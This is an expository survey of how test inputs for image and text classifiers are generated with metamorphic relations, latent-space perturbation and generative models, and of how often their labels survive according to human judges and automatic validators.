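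Huang and colleagues' filter, AEON, compares the few words around each change as well as the whole sentence, and scores how natural the new sentence sounds. Among the tests it kept, the share of false alarms fell from 44% to 26%, so a developer would still waste about one inspection in four. The filter uses BERT, and all five classifiers under test were built on BERT, so it may miss some of the same distinctions as they do.

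### Metamorphic relations

So far the expected label has always been the seed's label. A *metamorphic relation* is more general. It specifies how the outputs for two or more inputs should be related if the inputs are related in a certain way. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same output for x and −x, and a tester can check this without knowing the square of either. Another metamorphic relation is that two texts should get the same output if they are paraphrases.

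The expected output can also change in a predictable way. If a 6 is turned upside down, the tester can label it 9 and keep the test. For text, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from 44 earlier papers. In most of these, the answer should stay the same, but in many it should change. For instance, adding a negation should reverse the answer, and replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment.

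Relations in which the label changes test whether a classifier notices differences that matter, which relations with an unchanged label cannot do. But they need assumptions of their own, such as that negating a sentence changes the correct label. This assumption can fail when the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence says that a man is playing music, we can't tell whether he is performing for an audience, since he might be at home. The correct label is "neither" whether the second sentence says that he is performing for an audience or that he is not, so a relation that required the label to change would count a correct model as faulty.

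Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH, a tool that applies 36 of the relations to language models. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now several generations old. The models violated the relations in 18% of the tests. The highest rate, 80%, was for a relation that swaps two things in a question about how they are related, which should change the answer from "parent of" to "child of", for example. The researchers list this relation among those with few false positives, so the models seem to have handled such swaps badly.

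The researchers then examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. The other 38% were false positives, most often because the program had changed the input too much or too little. One test was supposed to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" and produced "apitpul", which few people would recognise. In other cases the comparison of the answers was wrong, for example when a model called Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and his "successor" in the other. The sample contained equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real errors among all violations may differ. One of the tested models, Hermes 2, also wrote many of the altered inputs, which could have biased its results.

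The study suggests that testers cannot recognise false positives by repeating the test, even though language models do not always give the same answer twice. When the researchers ran the violating tests ten times, only 21% of the real errors occurred every time, compared with 46% of the false positives caused by a badly altered input. If the alteration changes the input's meaning, a good model will give a different answer from the original one every time. Keeping only the failures that recur would therefore favour the tests with wrong labels.

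*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later overview by the same research group, concludes that the ambiguity of language makes false positives hard to avoid. Relations for ordinary software can be exact, but not every proposed relation is true. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model proposed that adding spaces to the end of a file in YAML, a format for configuration files, should not change its content. This is nearly always correct, but in certain blocks of text the spaces are part of the content, so the test reported a bug where there was none.

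### What a tight limit leaves untested

Testers can make wrong labels rare by keeping every change very small, but the tests can then find only one kind of fault. Dunn and colleagues explain that if no pixel may change by more than ε, the tests show only whether the classifier is sensitive to changes of that size. Their classifier that told castles from palaces by the weather would easily pass such tests if it recognised clouds reliably, since no change that small turns a cloudy sky into a clear one.

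Tests made from small changes also stay close to their seeds. If none of the seeds is a 7 with a bar through it, adding faint noise will not produce one. In their later study, Riccio and Tonella note that such generators may leave large regions of valid inputs untested. They consider pixel noise more relevant to security, where an attacker may add it on purpose, than to everyday reliability, because a working camera seldom produces such noise.

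A tighter limit does not guarantee that a larger share of the reported failures is real, because that share depends on the ratio of the classifier's error rate to the rate of wrong labels, and a tighter limit lowers both rates. A fragile classifier still fails on many nearly unchanged images, so tightening the limit is worthwhile. A robust classifier may make no mistakes within the safe range. The tester can then either accept a suite that finds no failures or loosen the limit until failures appear, but the seeds' labels are least reliable for these more heavily changed images.

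## Getting the label from a generative model

Testers who want inputs that differ more from existing examples can use a *generative model* to create new ones. They choose a class, such as the digit 5, ask the model for an image of it, and use that class as the label. Nobody has to label the image afterwards, but the label is correct only if the image shows the requested class.

### From random numbers to an image

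A generative model turns a list of random numbers, called the *latent vector* and written z, into an image that resembles its training images. The *latent space* is the set of all possible latent vectors. Test generators mostly use three types of model.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a training image into a latent vector, with some randomness added, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images and pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, a tester can therefore draw random numbers from that distribution and use the decoder to turn them into a new image.

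A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to remove the differences that the discriminator detects. Maryam and colleagues note that GAN images are often more realistic than those of a VAE. However, training is less stable, and the generator may produce only some of the variety in the data.

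To train a *diffusion model*, a program adds noise to real images in many small steps until little else is left, and the model learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This produces very realistic photographs but is slow. In Maryam and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model took almost a second to generate one MNIST digit, while a VAE and a GAN each took less than a thousandth of a second.

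With all three types, a small change to z can alter an object's pose, colour or style and still give a realistic image. A search program can therefore change z instead of individual pixels. Sometimes this also gives it fewer numbers to search over. For example, Maryam and colleagues' GAN for digits has 100 latent numbers, compared with the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

### Asking for a class

So far the tester has no control over which digit appears. A *class-conditional generator* takes the class y as a second input, so its output is g(z, y). During training, both halves of a conditional GAN or VAE receive the label of each image. In a GAN, the discriminator can then reject a perfect 3 if it comes with the label 5, so the generator learns to draw the digit that matches the label. Many diffusion models take a text prompt instead of a class. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that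 guide every step of the noise removal.

Dunn and colleagues write the result as

O(g(z, y)) = y,

meaning that the true label of the generated image is the class the tester asked for. They state this as a property of the generator, but training only makes a match likely. The generator learns the classes from a finite number of labelled examples, just as the classifier under test does, and it can make mistakes for the same reasons.

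A generator that satisfied the equation for every z and could produce every valid image would be equivalent to the function O, since anyone could label an image by finding the y that produces it. A real generator's task is easier because it only needs to produce clear, typical examples of each class, so its labels can be more reliable than the classifier's outputs. This advantage shrinks when a search targets unusual images.

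Generators sometimes produce images that don't clearly show the requested class. When Maryam and colleagues asked a GAN for CIFAR-10 images, the classifier under test recognised the requested class in 69 of 100. The same classifier is right on about 86% of real CIFAR-10 images, so some of the GAN's images probably showed the object poorly. For a diffusion model, the count was 87 of 100. Both counts depend on the classifier's own predictions, so they are only a rough guide to what the images show.

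### Altering the early layers of a generator

Dunn and colleagues start from BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN trained on ImageNet. They pick a class y and a random latent vector z, from which BigGAN generates a seed image with the assigned label y. The tester can generate as many labelled seeds as needed. The method changes each seed while BigGAN is generating it.

BigGAN has 18 layers, and each passes a large set of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. If o stands for the output of a layer and gᵢ for the calculation in layer i, the method adds a perturbation p at each step:

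oᵢ = gᵢ(oᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ.

All the perturbations start at zero. The program calculates which small changes to them would raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class, makes those changes, and repeats until that class leads by a set margin. Making one test takes about 0.8 minutes. The similarity constraint limits the L2 norm of all the perturbations together. The researchers did not enforce it, because the perturbations grew slowly and were still small enough when the classifier's output changed.

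The generative model's early layers determine what objects are in the image and where, while later ones have more effect on edges, materials and colours. Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six layers. Such a change may move a dog across a lawn, which alters many pixels but still leaves a picture of a dog. All of the 1,000 tests they measured differed from their seeds by much more than the usual limits on pixel changes.

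To check whether the labels stay correct after such changes, the researchers rely on earlier experiments. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) had five people vote on each image. In about 80% of the tests, the majority said the altered image still showed the seed's class. In one example, the sky over a volcano darkened, lava erupted and rocks appeared in the foreground. The classifier's output changed to "goldfish", although the picture still plainly showed a volcano.

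The 80% figure excludes errors in the seeds themselves. The five people first judged the unaltered seeds, and the researchers dropped any that the majority rejected. For each classifier and type of change, people judged 192 seeds on average and rejected 53, or 28%, for not showing the requested class. The classifier had assigned the requested class to all of these seeds, so its agreement was not enough to show that a seed was right. The later paper nevertheless cites the experiments as evidence that BigGAN consistently generates the requested class.

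The two sources of error combine. If λ₀ is the share of seeds that do not show the requested class, and λ₁ is the share of good seeds that lose their class during the search, then the share of wrong labels in the suite is

λ = 1 − (1 − λ₀)(1 − λ₁).

With 28% and 20%, λ is about 42%. This assumes that the 80% refers only to tests from accepted seeds, as the voting procedure suggests, and that altering a bad seed does not repair it. If no people remove the bad seeds, a tester should therefore expect well below 80% of the labels to be right.

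### What the altered images revealed

Labels of this quality can still help show what a classifier relies on. Dunn and colleagues trained eight classifiers, each to separate two classes by an irrelevant feature, including the one that told castles from palaces by the weather. They generated 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and compared every test with its seed. The table gives the share of tests in which the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the way expected from the fault.

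| Irrelevant feature | First class | Second class | From first to second | From second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong or weak colours | alp | volcano | 94% | 88% |
| clear or cloudy sky | palace | castle | 67% | 73% |
| snow or grass | wolf | husky | 68% | 36% |
| leaves around the fruit | orange | lemon | 69% | 11% |
| screen on or off | screen | monitor | 48% | 32% |
| tongue in or out | German shepherd | golden retriever | 25% | 34% |
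| direction of slope | screwdriver | ballpoint pen | 21% | 9% |
| side of the handle | coffee mug | cup | 15% | 16% |

The comparison works even if some labels are wrong. If most of the palace images that the classifier labels as castles contain clouds, a developer can suspect that the clouds may be affecting the label, even if a few of the buildings actually look like castles now. The figures are not error rates, because the search continues until the classifier fails. The researchers also knew which feature to look for in each case, and a developer would not.

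The results also depend on which images the generator can produce. Many tests removed the leaves from around an orange, but few added leaves to a lemon. Dunn and colleagues suspect that BigGAN seldom produces lemons surrounded by leaves. A fault can go unnoticed if the generator never produces the images that would reveal it.

When the researchers tested EfficientNet-B4, then one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, they easily produced at least 200 reported failures for every pair of classes. They found no simple pattern like the cloudy sky, and conclude that the network relies mainly on features that people cannot name. But some of the images may also have changed class, and a developer with no pattern to go by would have to judge them one at a time.

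Dunn and colleagues then gave these tests to two networks trained to resist pixel noise. The networks matched the labels on 56% and 53% of the tests that other researchers' pixel methods would produce for EfficientNet, but on only 27% and 24% of the tests made with BigGAN. Dunn and colleagues infer that the two methods find different faults. Wrong labels probably account for part of the gap, because even a perfect classifier would disagree with a fifth or more of the BigGAN labels.

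The earlier paper also supports the conclusion. An ordinary ResNet50 network changed its output only after an average change of size 89 to the first six layers, while changes of 33 and 29 were enough for two versions trained to resist pixel noise. Training the networks to resist noise thus made them more sensitive to changes in shape and layout.

### Searching for images that confuse the classifier

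A conditional VAE can supply labelled images in the same way as BigGAN. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, nest one conditional VAE inside another. Encoded training images do not exactly follow a normal distribution, so a random draw from that distribution can land where no real image would be encoded. The second VAE learns how the encoded images are distributed, which makes random draws more realistic.

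To generate a test, the program picks a class at random, chooses a latent vector u, and passes both through the two decoders to produce an image. It then runs the classifier on the image. If the output differs from the chosen class, the program keeps the image and labels it with that class, unless it has already kept one with nearly the same u.

Byun and colleagues compared drawing u at random with searching for values of u that produce images on which the classifier is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the program runs the classifier several times on the same image, each time with some randomly chosen neurons switched off, and records how much the outputs vary. The search also favours latent vectors near the centre of the distribution, scoring them by the sum of e^(−uᵢ²) over all the numbers in u, because vectors far from the centre tend to give unrealistic images.

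Each method ran until it had reported 1,000 failures. People then checked whether each image was valid and matched its label. Fashion-MNIST, the second dataset in the table, contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Choice of u | Images generated | Reported failures | Image and label both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random | 300,256 | 1,000 | 663 |
| MNIST | search | 3,324 | 1,000 | 310 |
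| Fashion-MNIST | random | 12,128 | 1,000 | 687 |
| Fashion-MNIST | search | 3,617 | 1,000 | 542 |

Of the roughly 300,000 random MNIST images, 337 (about one in 900) were bad tests that the classifier failed, but these made up a third of the reported failures. The generator's true error rate may be a little higher, because nobody checked the images on which the classifier agreed with the label.

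The search made real mistakes about 40 times as common among the generated images, but it made bad tests about 185 times as common. We would expect this if the classifier is good, because a good classifier should be much less uncertain about a clear 4 than about a shape between a 4 and a 9 or one that is no digit at all. The credit for central latent vectors keeps images typical of the training data as a whole, but it does not ensure that they show the requested digit.

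Random drawing also took less time, under 6 minutes for MNIST compared with nearly 18 for the search. Byun and colleagues conclude that random drawing was the better method, at least with this measure of uncertainty. People took about two seconds to check each image, and only had to judge whether its label was acceptable. For CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of airport runways, the VAEs produced images too poor to use, so the experiment covers only small greyscale images.

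### Moving a seed through latent space

An autoencoder can also be used to alter a labelled image. SINVAD, a tool by Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, takes an image from the test set as its seed. The encoder E converts the seed into a latent vector. The program makes many copies of this vector, adds random noise to each, and has the decoder turn them back into images. It then gives each new image i a score, where i₀ is the seed and lower is better:

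- infinity, if the classifier's output for i is the same as for i₀;
- |E(i) − E(i₀)|, the distance between the two latent vectors, if the output is different.

The program keeps the vectors with the lowest scores, combines them in pairs, adds a little more noise and resets some of the numbers to the seed's values. After many rounds, it has an image that is close to the seed but gets a different output from the classifier.

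If a tester treats this image as a failed test, it is assigned the seed's label, although no step of the search checks what the new image shows. The VAE receives no class as input, so nothing keeps the image in the seed's class. As with the 5 that closes into a 6, a small step in latent space may close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9. The search then counts the classifier's correct answer as a success. *SINVAD* (2020), the workshop paper that introduced the tool, includes an image that could be either digit.

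Good autoencoders make this kind of error hard to notice. If a program blends the latent vectors of a 4 and a 9, nearly every intermediate image looks like a digit someone might have written, so a validity check would accept the whole series. Blending the pixels instead produces what looks like two digits printed on top of each other.

Kang and colleagues want the search to produce ambiguous images. They reason that if the search stays among realistic images, and the classifier handles realistic images well, then only truly ambiguous images can confuse it. People who rated the results found them more ambiguous than images with pixel noise. Such images are useful for studying where a classifier's boundary between two classes lies. But to the extent that Kang and colleagues are right, a changed output is weaker evidence of an error, because an ambiguous image has no clear true label. They point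 out that Byun's conditional model makes ambiguous images harder to produce, which is an advantage for a tester who needs labels.

A seed can stop matching its label when the VAE rebuilds it, before the search begins. Kang and colleagues passed an oddly written 7 through several VAEs with very small latent spaces. One returned a 3, another a 9 and a third a 4. For ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, a classifier was right on 67.4% of the originals, 32.6% of the copies rebuilt by a simple VAE and 59.5% of those rebuilt by a much larger one. Blurring probably explains most of the lost accuracy, but it would still help to compare each seed with its rebuilt version before searching.

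SINVAD can produce useful results without a label for every new image. Its *class escape rate* is the share of searches from one class that reach an image the classifier assigns to a chosen other class. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up the labels of certain pairs of classes, such as 0 and 1, in the training data. On MNIST, with up to 10% of the labels mixed, the rise in the escape rate correlated at 0.877 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary test error. The method compares each classifier with one trained on clean labels, so images that really change class affect both rates, and their effects should partly cancel out.

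### Samples without a seed or a class

A tester can also draw a random z and give it to a generator that takes no class as input. The result may be a good digit, but it comes with no label, because the tester didn't request a class and the generator didn't start from a labelled image. Byun and colleagues note that a plain VAE can generate images but not labels, and that adding the labels takes a lot of time. For this reason, both SINVAD and Maryam and colleagues' VAE-based generator start from encoded test images.

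Dunn and colleagues (2020) recommend getting the label from a conditional generator, but mention the alternative of assuming that the classifier's first output is correct and using it as the label. With this self-labelling, if the classifier misreads the first image, every test made from that image also gets the wrong label.

Some uses do not need a label. *DiffGAN* (2024) searches the input space of a GAN for images on which two classifiers behave differently. If the classifiers give different answers for a valid image with one true label, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

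### Text prompts in place of labels

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can draw almost anything described in words, so a tester need not train a generator for each set of classes. The prompt takes the place of y, which creates new ways for the label to be wrong, because a prompt and a class do not always mean the same thing. For example, "a photo of a crane" fits two of ImageNet's classes, the bird and the machine. A picture can also show the object named in the prompt next to a larger object from another class.

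The model may also ignore part of the prompt. *Noise Projection* (2025) notes that images often do not match complex prompts. In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), the model SDXL scored about 60 out of 100 on GenEval, a test of how well images follow prompts, and about 63 with the paper's improvement. GenEval's prompts also specify colours, numbers and positions of objects, so a prompt that names a single class should succeed more often. Newer models do better. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) describes the output of Google's Imagen 3 as "near-perfect text-to-image generation".

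The *guidance scale* is a setting that controls how closely a diffusion model follows the prompt, with lower values allowing more variety. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 to generate seeds and 1.4 while the search was altering them. They say this choice helps the altered images keep their label. But by their own description of the scale, the lower value should make the images more likely to lose their label, because the model follows the prompt less closely while the search is trying to change the classifier's output.

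*Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023) presents GenFuzzer, a tool that deliberately changes an image's label. It starts with a photograph and its caption, such as a dog sitting in the back seat of a car with sunglasses on. One network marks the dog's area in the photograph, and another program replaces "dog" in the caption with "panda". Stable Diffusion then redraws only the marked area to fit the new caption, and the tool labels the result "panda". It repeats this for every other class in the dataset.

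GenFuzzer checks each new picture with three automatic scores. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, measures how well the picture matches the prompt. SSIM compares the picture's brightness, contrast and structure with those of the original photograph. FID uses a neural network to extract visual features from images and measures the distance between them. It usually compares collections of images, but GenFuzzer uses it to compare each new picture with its original.

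Only the CLIP score is directly relevant to whether the new label is correct. If Stable Diffusion ignored the prompt and left the dog in the car, the picture would still get excellent SSIM and FID scores. Its CLIP score may also be too high, because a picture of a dog wearing sunglasses in the back seat still matches most of the words in the panda prompt.

The share of images that passed the CLIP check was 98% for a collection of leaf images and 58% for animal photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For CIFAR-10, Missaoui and colleagues give 20.56%, but they count 226 images out of 1,800, which is 12.6%. They attribute the low rate to the low resolution of CIFAR-10 images. Their main result is that the new images activated more parts of the tested networks than noisy copies did, which can be measured without knowing whether any label is right.

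*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes DeepTheia, a tool that generates images from a seed image and a prompt. It sorts them into a grid by their features, so that developers can see which kinds of image a classifier fails on. To generate a pizza image, for example, DeepTheia adds noise to the latent version of a pizza photograph, then removes it over 50 steps, guided by the prompt "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed". It uses a version of Stable Diffusion that Zohdinasab fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures of the same class.

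Zohdinasab writes that the prompt "guarantees label preservation", but elsewhere in the thesis claims this only "with high probability". The human study in the thesis asked people which of two groups of images looked more alike, so it did not test whether the pizza images still showed pizza. There is reason to doubt that labels are preserved, because people judged that about half of the valid teddy bear images from Maryam and colleagues' diffusion-based generator no longer showed a teddy bear.

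More recent work on image generation measures how well an image matches its prompt separately from the quality of the image. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* uses a score called Gecko for the match and FID for quality. A tester can't rely on FID to check labels, because it takes no account of them. If a generator drew flawless digits but swapped all the 5s and 6s, the FID of the whole collection would not change. *Noise Projection* asks a model that can read both images and text to rate each match from 0 to 99. It also has a model describe the image and compares the description with the prompt. Both checks come closer to what a tester needs, although they require trusting another model instead of the generator.

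### How this differs from changing an existing image

When a tester slightly alters an existing image, the label comes from a judgement about that image, usually made by a person. Smaller alterations bring the share of wrong labels down towards the error rate of the original dataset. A generator's label comes instead from a rule it has learned from many other images. Making smaller changes during the search reduces λ₁, the share of labels lost in the search, but not λ₀, the share of seeds that do not show the requested class. If λ₀ is 28% for BigGAN, limiting the search cannot bring the share of wrong labels below 28%.

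Generators make up for this by varying things that pixel noise and rotation cannot change, such as the shape of an object, its surroundings or the weather. A tester does not have to think of these changes in advance. Dunn and colleagues point out that the images do not need to look real either. If a classifier recognises an odd-looking palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear, it is relying on the wrong feature.

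The variety is also limited, because a generator mostly reproduces what is common in its training data. Kang and colleagues warn that if a collection of faces contains few people of a certain ethnicity or gender, a VAE trained on it will seldom generate faces like theirs. A tester could generate millions of faces and still miss a fault that affects this group. With a single labelled photograph of someone from the group, the tester could instead create tests by transforming it.

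Generators may also share mistakes with the classifier under test. Maryam and colleagues trained most of their generators on the same images as the classifiers, to make the comparison fair. If a shared dataset contains systematic errors, like the memos labelled "letter" in RVL-CDIP, both networks can learn them. The test then passes even though both the label and the classifier's output are wrong.

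## How often labels survive generation

Changing a labelled image and asking a generative model for a class both produce some images with wrong labels. Counting the wrong labels requires people to look at the images. In 2022, Riccio and Tonella showed people images from five test generators, which researchers had usually compared by the number of reported failures.

### Five generators, judged by people

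Two of the five generators alter pixels. DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of the image with small patches. SINVAD moves an image through the latent space of a generative model, and Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, alters the early layers of such a model. DeepJanus redraws the strokes of a digit.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers. Each tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. The researchers found no good way to turn ImageNet photographs into the kind of drawing that DeepJanus needs. The assigned label was always 5 for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet.

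A total of 220 people judged the images, two per image. For the digits, they picked the digit they saw or said there was none. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the class the classifier predicted, another real-world object or no real object. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two people disagreed. The table gives the share of the remaining images that were valid, and the share of those valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

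| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

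Every image had already changed the classifier's output, so the "label kept" columns also give the share of valid reported failures that were real mistakes.

On MNIST and ImageNet, DLFuzz kept nearly every label, which matches what its developers found when they checked by eye. On SVHN it kept only half, although it adds the same kind of noise. Riccio and Tonella point out that the pixel-based tools, if they limit changes at all, limit only the size of each one, so many small changes can add up to a large one. But SVHN photographs are also blurry and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may misread even an unaltered one. Nobody labelled the unaltered seeds, so we can't tell how much of the loss the noise caused.

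The two people agreed on 74 of SINVAD's 100 SVHN images and recognised 67 of these as house numbers, but they saw a 5 in only about six. SINVAD's autoencoder receives no class as input, so a step in latent space can turn a 5 into another believable digit.

Riccio and Tonella suggest a further cause, which is that SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, does not keep the values inside the generative model within the range that occurred in training. This may explain why many of its ImageNet pictures were incoherent, but it is a weaker explanation for house numbers that looked convincing. Feature Perturbations uses both a class input and limits on the values, and it still lost more than half of its SVHN labels.

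The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. SINVAD's 83% is five out of six images, because people disagreed on 10 of its 20 images and judged four of the others invalid. Feature Perturbations kept the label in all 20 of its images, but a tool that keeps the label 86% of the time would also get 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time.

Discarding the images that people disagree on also adds uncertainty, because those images are probably the most likely to have lost their label. For DLFuzz on SVHN, people confirmed the label in 35 of 100 images and disagreed with each other on 27, so anywhere from 35% to 62% of the images could have kept their label.

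The study also tested only one class per dataset. One extra stroke can turn a 5 into a 6, but other digits may be harder to change.

### Three types of generative model

Maryam and colleagues later compared variational autoencoders (VAEs), GANs and diffusion models, using the same search program for all three. They tested classifiers for MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. For each combination they generated 100 seeds, dropped those the classifier got wrong, and searched from each remaining seed for up to 250 rounds. They ran every search twice, making the first change to the latent vector ten times as large the second time.

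Two people again judged each image, and 364 people took part in all. The table shows how many of the valid images still had the seed's label. "Small" and "large" refer to the size of the first change.

| Images | VAE, small | VAE, large | GAN, small | GAN, large | Diffusion, small | Diffusion, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 of 2 | 36 of 73 | 5 of 6 | 42 of 67 | 6 of 20 | 12 of 35 |
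| SVHN | 7 of 17 | 8 of 26 | 5 of 11 | 15 of 30 | 15 of 26 | 4 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 17 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 21 | 5 of 22 | 29 of 47 | 37 of 54 |
| Teddy bear | 9 of 11 | 9 of 14 | 23 of 63 | 23 of 71 | 39 of 79 | 46 of 82 |
| Pizza | 21 of 23 | 15 of 20 | 36 of 77 | 44 of 86 | 65 of 70 | 63 of 73 |

The searches reported 1,819 failures in total. People agreed that 1,177 of the images were valid, and 634 of these had kept their label, so they confirmed only 35% of the reported failures as real mistakes. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the other 65% include images on which the two people disagreed.

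No type of model was best throughout. Diffusion models kept far more labels than GANs on photographs but did worse on handwritten digits, perhaps because the researchers had adapted them from a model trained on colour pictures. The VAEs kept a high share of their ImageNet labels, but the classifier recognised only 14 of their 100 teddy bears and 25 of their 100 pizzas before the search. With the larger first change, the search made the classifier fail on these in fewer than three rounds on average, so the images had changed little. The high share mostly reflects how easily poor images confuse the classifier.

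Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes make images more likely to lose their labels. Over all tasks, 55% of the valid images kept their label after a small first change and 53% after a large one, while the number of reported failures rose from 715 to 1,104. However, the two settings overlap, because the program enlarges its changes when it makes no progress, so a search that starts with small changes can end with large ones. The setting did seem to matter for diffusion models on SVHN, where 15 of 26 images kept their label after a small first change and 4 of 22 after a large one.

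A label preservation rate measured on one class may not apply to others. With the small first change, the diffusion models kept 93% of the pizza labels but only 49% of the teddy bear labels, even though the classifier, type of generator and search program were the same. A pizza with rearranged toppings is still a pizza, while changes to a teddy bear's face may turn it into a different toy or animal. Riccio and Tonella's high ImageNet figures come only from pizzas, so they may not apply to other classes either.

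### Newer generators

More recent generators keep more labels, but not all of them. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weißl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, which attaches a small trainable network to a fixed diffusion model. For each image, HyNeA adjusts the small network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while penalising pixel differences from the original. In a test with ImageNet classes, people said the original object was still present in 79% of cases for HyNeA, compared with 46% for Maryam and colleagues' diffusion-based generator and 29% for Mimicry, which mixes the latent vectors of two images in a GAN.

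In this small comparison, twenty people judged 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and only four from the older diffusion-based generator. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If people often disagree about whether an image shows a pizza, the percentage of "preserved" labels doesn't show how much doubt there is about individual images.

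Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to improve Mimicry's images by making them more typical. Their method, *truncation*, moves a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Truncation with ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a smaller ψ moves it closer to the average. People then judged whether each image was a plausible example of its class. On MNIST, 11 of 25 images passed without truncation, 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 of 25 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17 at ψ = 0.6. With so few images, only the largest of these differences is likely to be more than chance. The images had also already passed an automatic screening that relied partly on the classifier under test.

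### Software that checks validity

Asking people about every image is expensive, so researchers have built *validators*, programs that decide whether a generated input is valid. One approach uses an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. It learns to rebuild only images like those, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests that the image does not belong to the task.

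The two best-known validators of this kind, DAIV and SelfOracle, differ mainly in how they set the threshold for a large difference. DAIV needs a second collection of images that certainly do not belong, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates them from ordinary images. SelfOracle uses only ordinary images. It fits a statistical distribution to their reconstruction errors and sets the threshold so that it would reject, say, one ordinary image in 10,000.

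DeepSVDD instead measures how far an image lies from a common centre in a space of learned features. A neural network turns each image into a point in this space, and training pulls the points for the training images towards the centre. The validator rejects any new image whose point falls outside a sphere that contains at least 90% of the training points.

A tester can also give a language model that accepts images the test image and a written definition of validity, and ask whether the image is valid. This requires no training. In preliminary experiments, adding labelled examples to the instructions made the answers worse, because the models tended to repeat the examples' labels.

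*DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach and trained a validator on people's verdicts. The researchers took VGG16, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and replaced its last layers with new ones that output "valid" or "invalid". The images came from Riccio and Tonella's study, with a larger set of 480 for ImageNet. DeepNaqqal learned from 70% of the images, and the researchers tested it and six other validators on the remaining 30%. The table shows how often each one agreed with people.

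| Validator | Method | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | human verdicts | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| SelfOracle | reconstruction | 83% | 76% | 94% |
| DeepSVDD | distance | 83% | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | language model | 78% | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | language model | 78% | 68% | 90% |
| DAIV | reconstruction | 68% | 70% | 95% |
| LLaVA | language model | 67% | 61% | 87% |

Most of the images were valid, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. In Riccio and Tonella's data, people accepted 459 of the 478 MNIST images on which they agreed, and 296 of the 366 SVHN images. A program that accepted everything would be right about 96% of the time on MNIST and 81% on SVHN. Only DeepNaqqal did better on either dataset.

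DeepNaqqal is barely more accurate than accepting every image when the images come from a generator it wasn't trained on. Maryam and colleagues left each generator's images out of the training in turn and tested the validator on them. Its average accuracy was 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, compared with 95.9% and 81.0% for accepting every image. A tester with a new generator should therefore collect some human verdicts on its images before relying on the validator.

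The other validators lost accuracy on MNIST mainly by rejecting good digits. People agreed on 99 of the DLFuzz images and accepted all of them, but DAIV rejected 59 of these and GPT-5.1 about three quarters. DAIV probably rejected them because of the background, which is pure black in every MNIST image but slightly noisy after DLFuzz alters it. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1, which may make this mistake less often.

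On DeepXplore's digits, DAIV and SelfOracle did much worse than guessing. Each rejected at least 60 of the 75 images that people could read and accepted all 18 that people could not. Some of these 18 were probably the almost entirely black or white images that DeepXplore produces when it changes the lighting too much. A nearly blank image may be easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct, even though it shows no digit.

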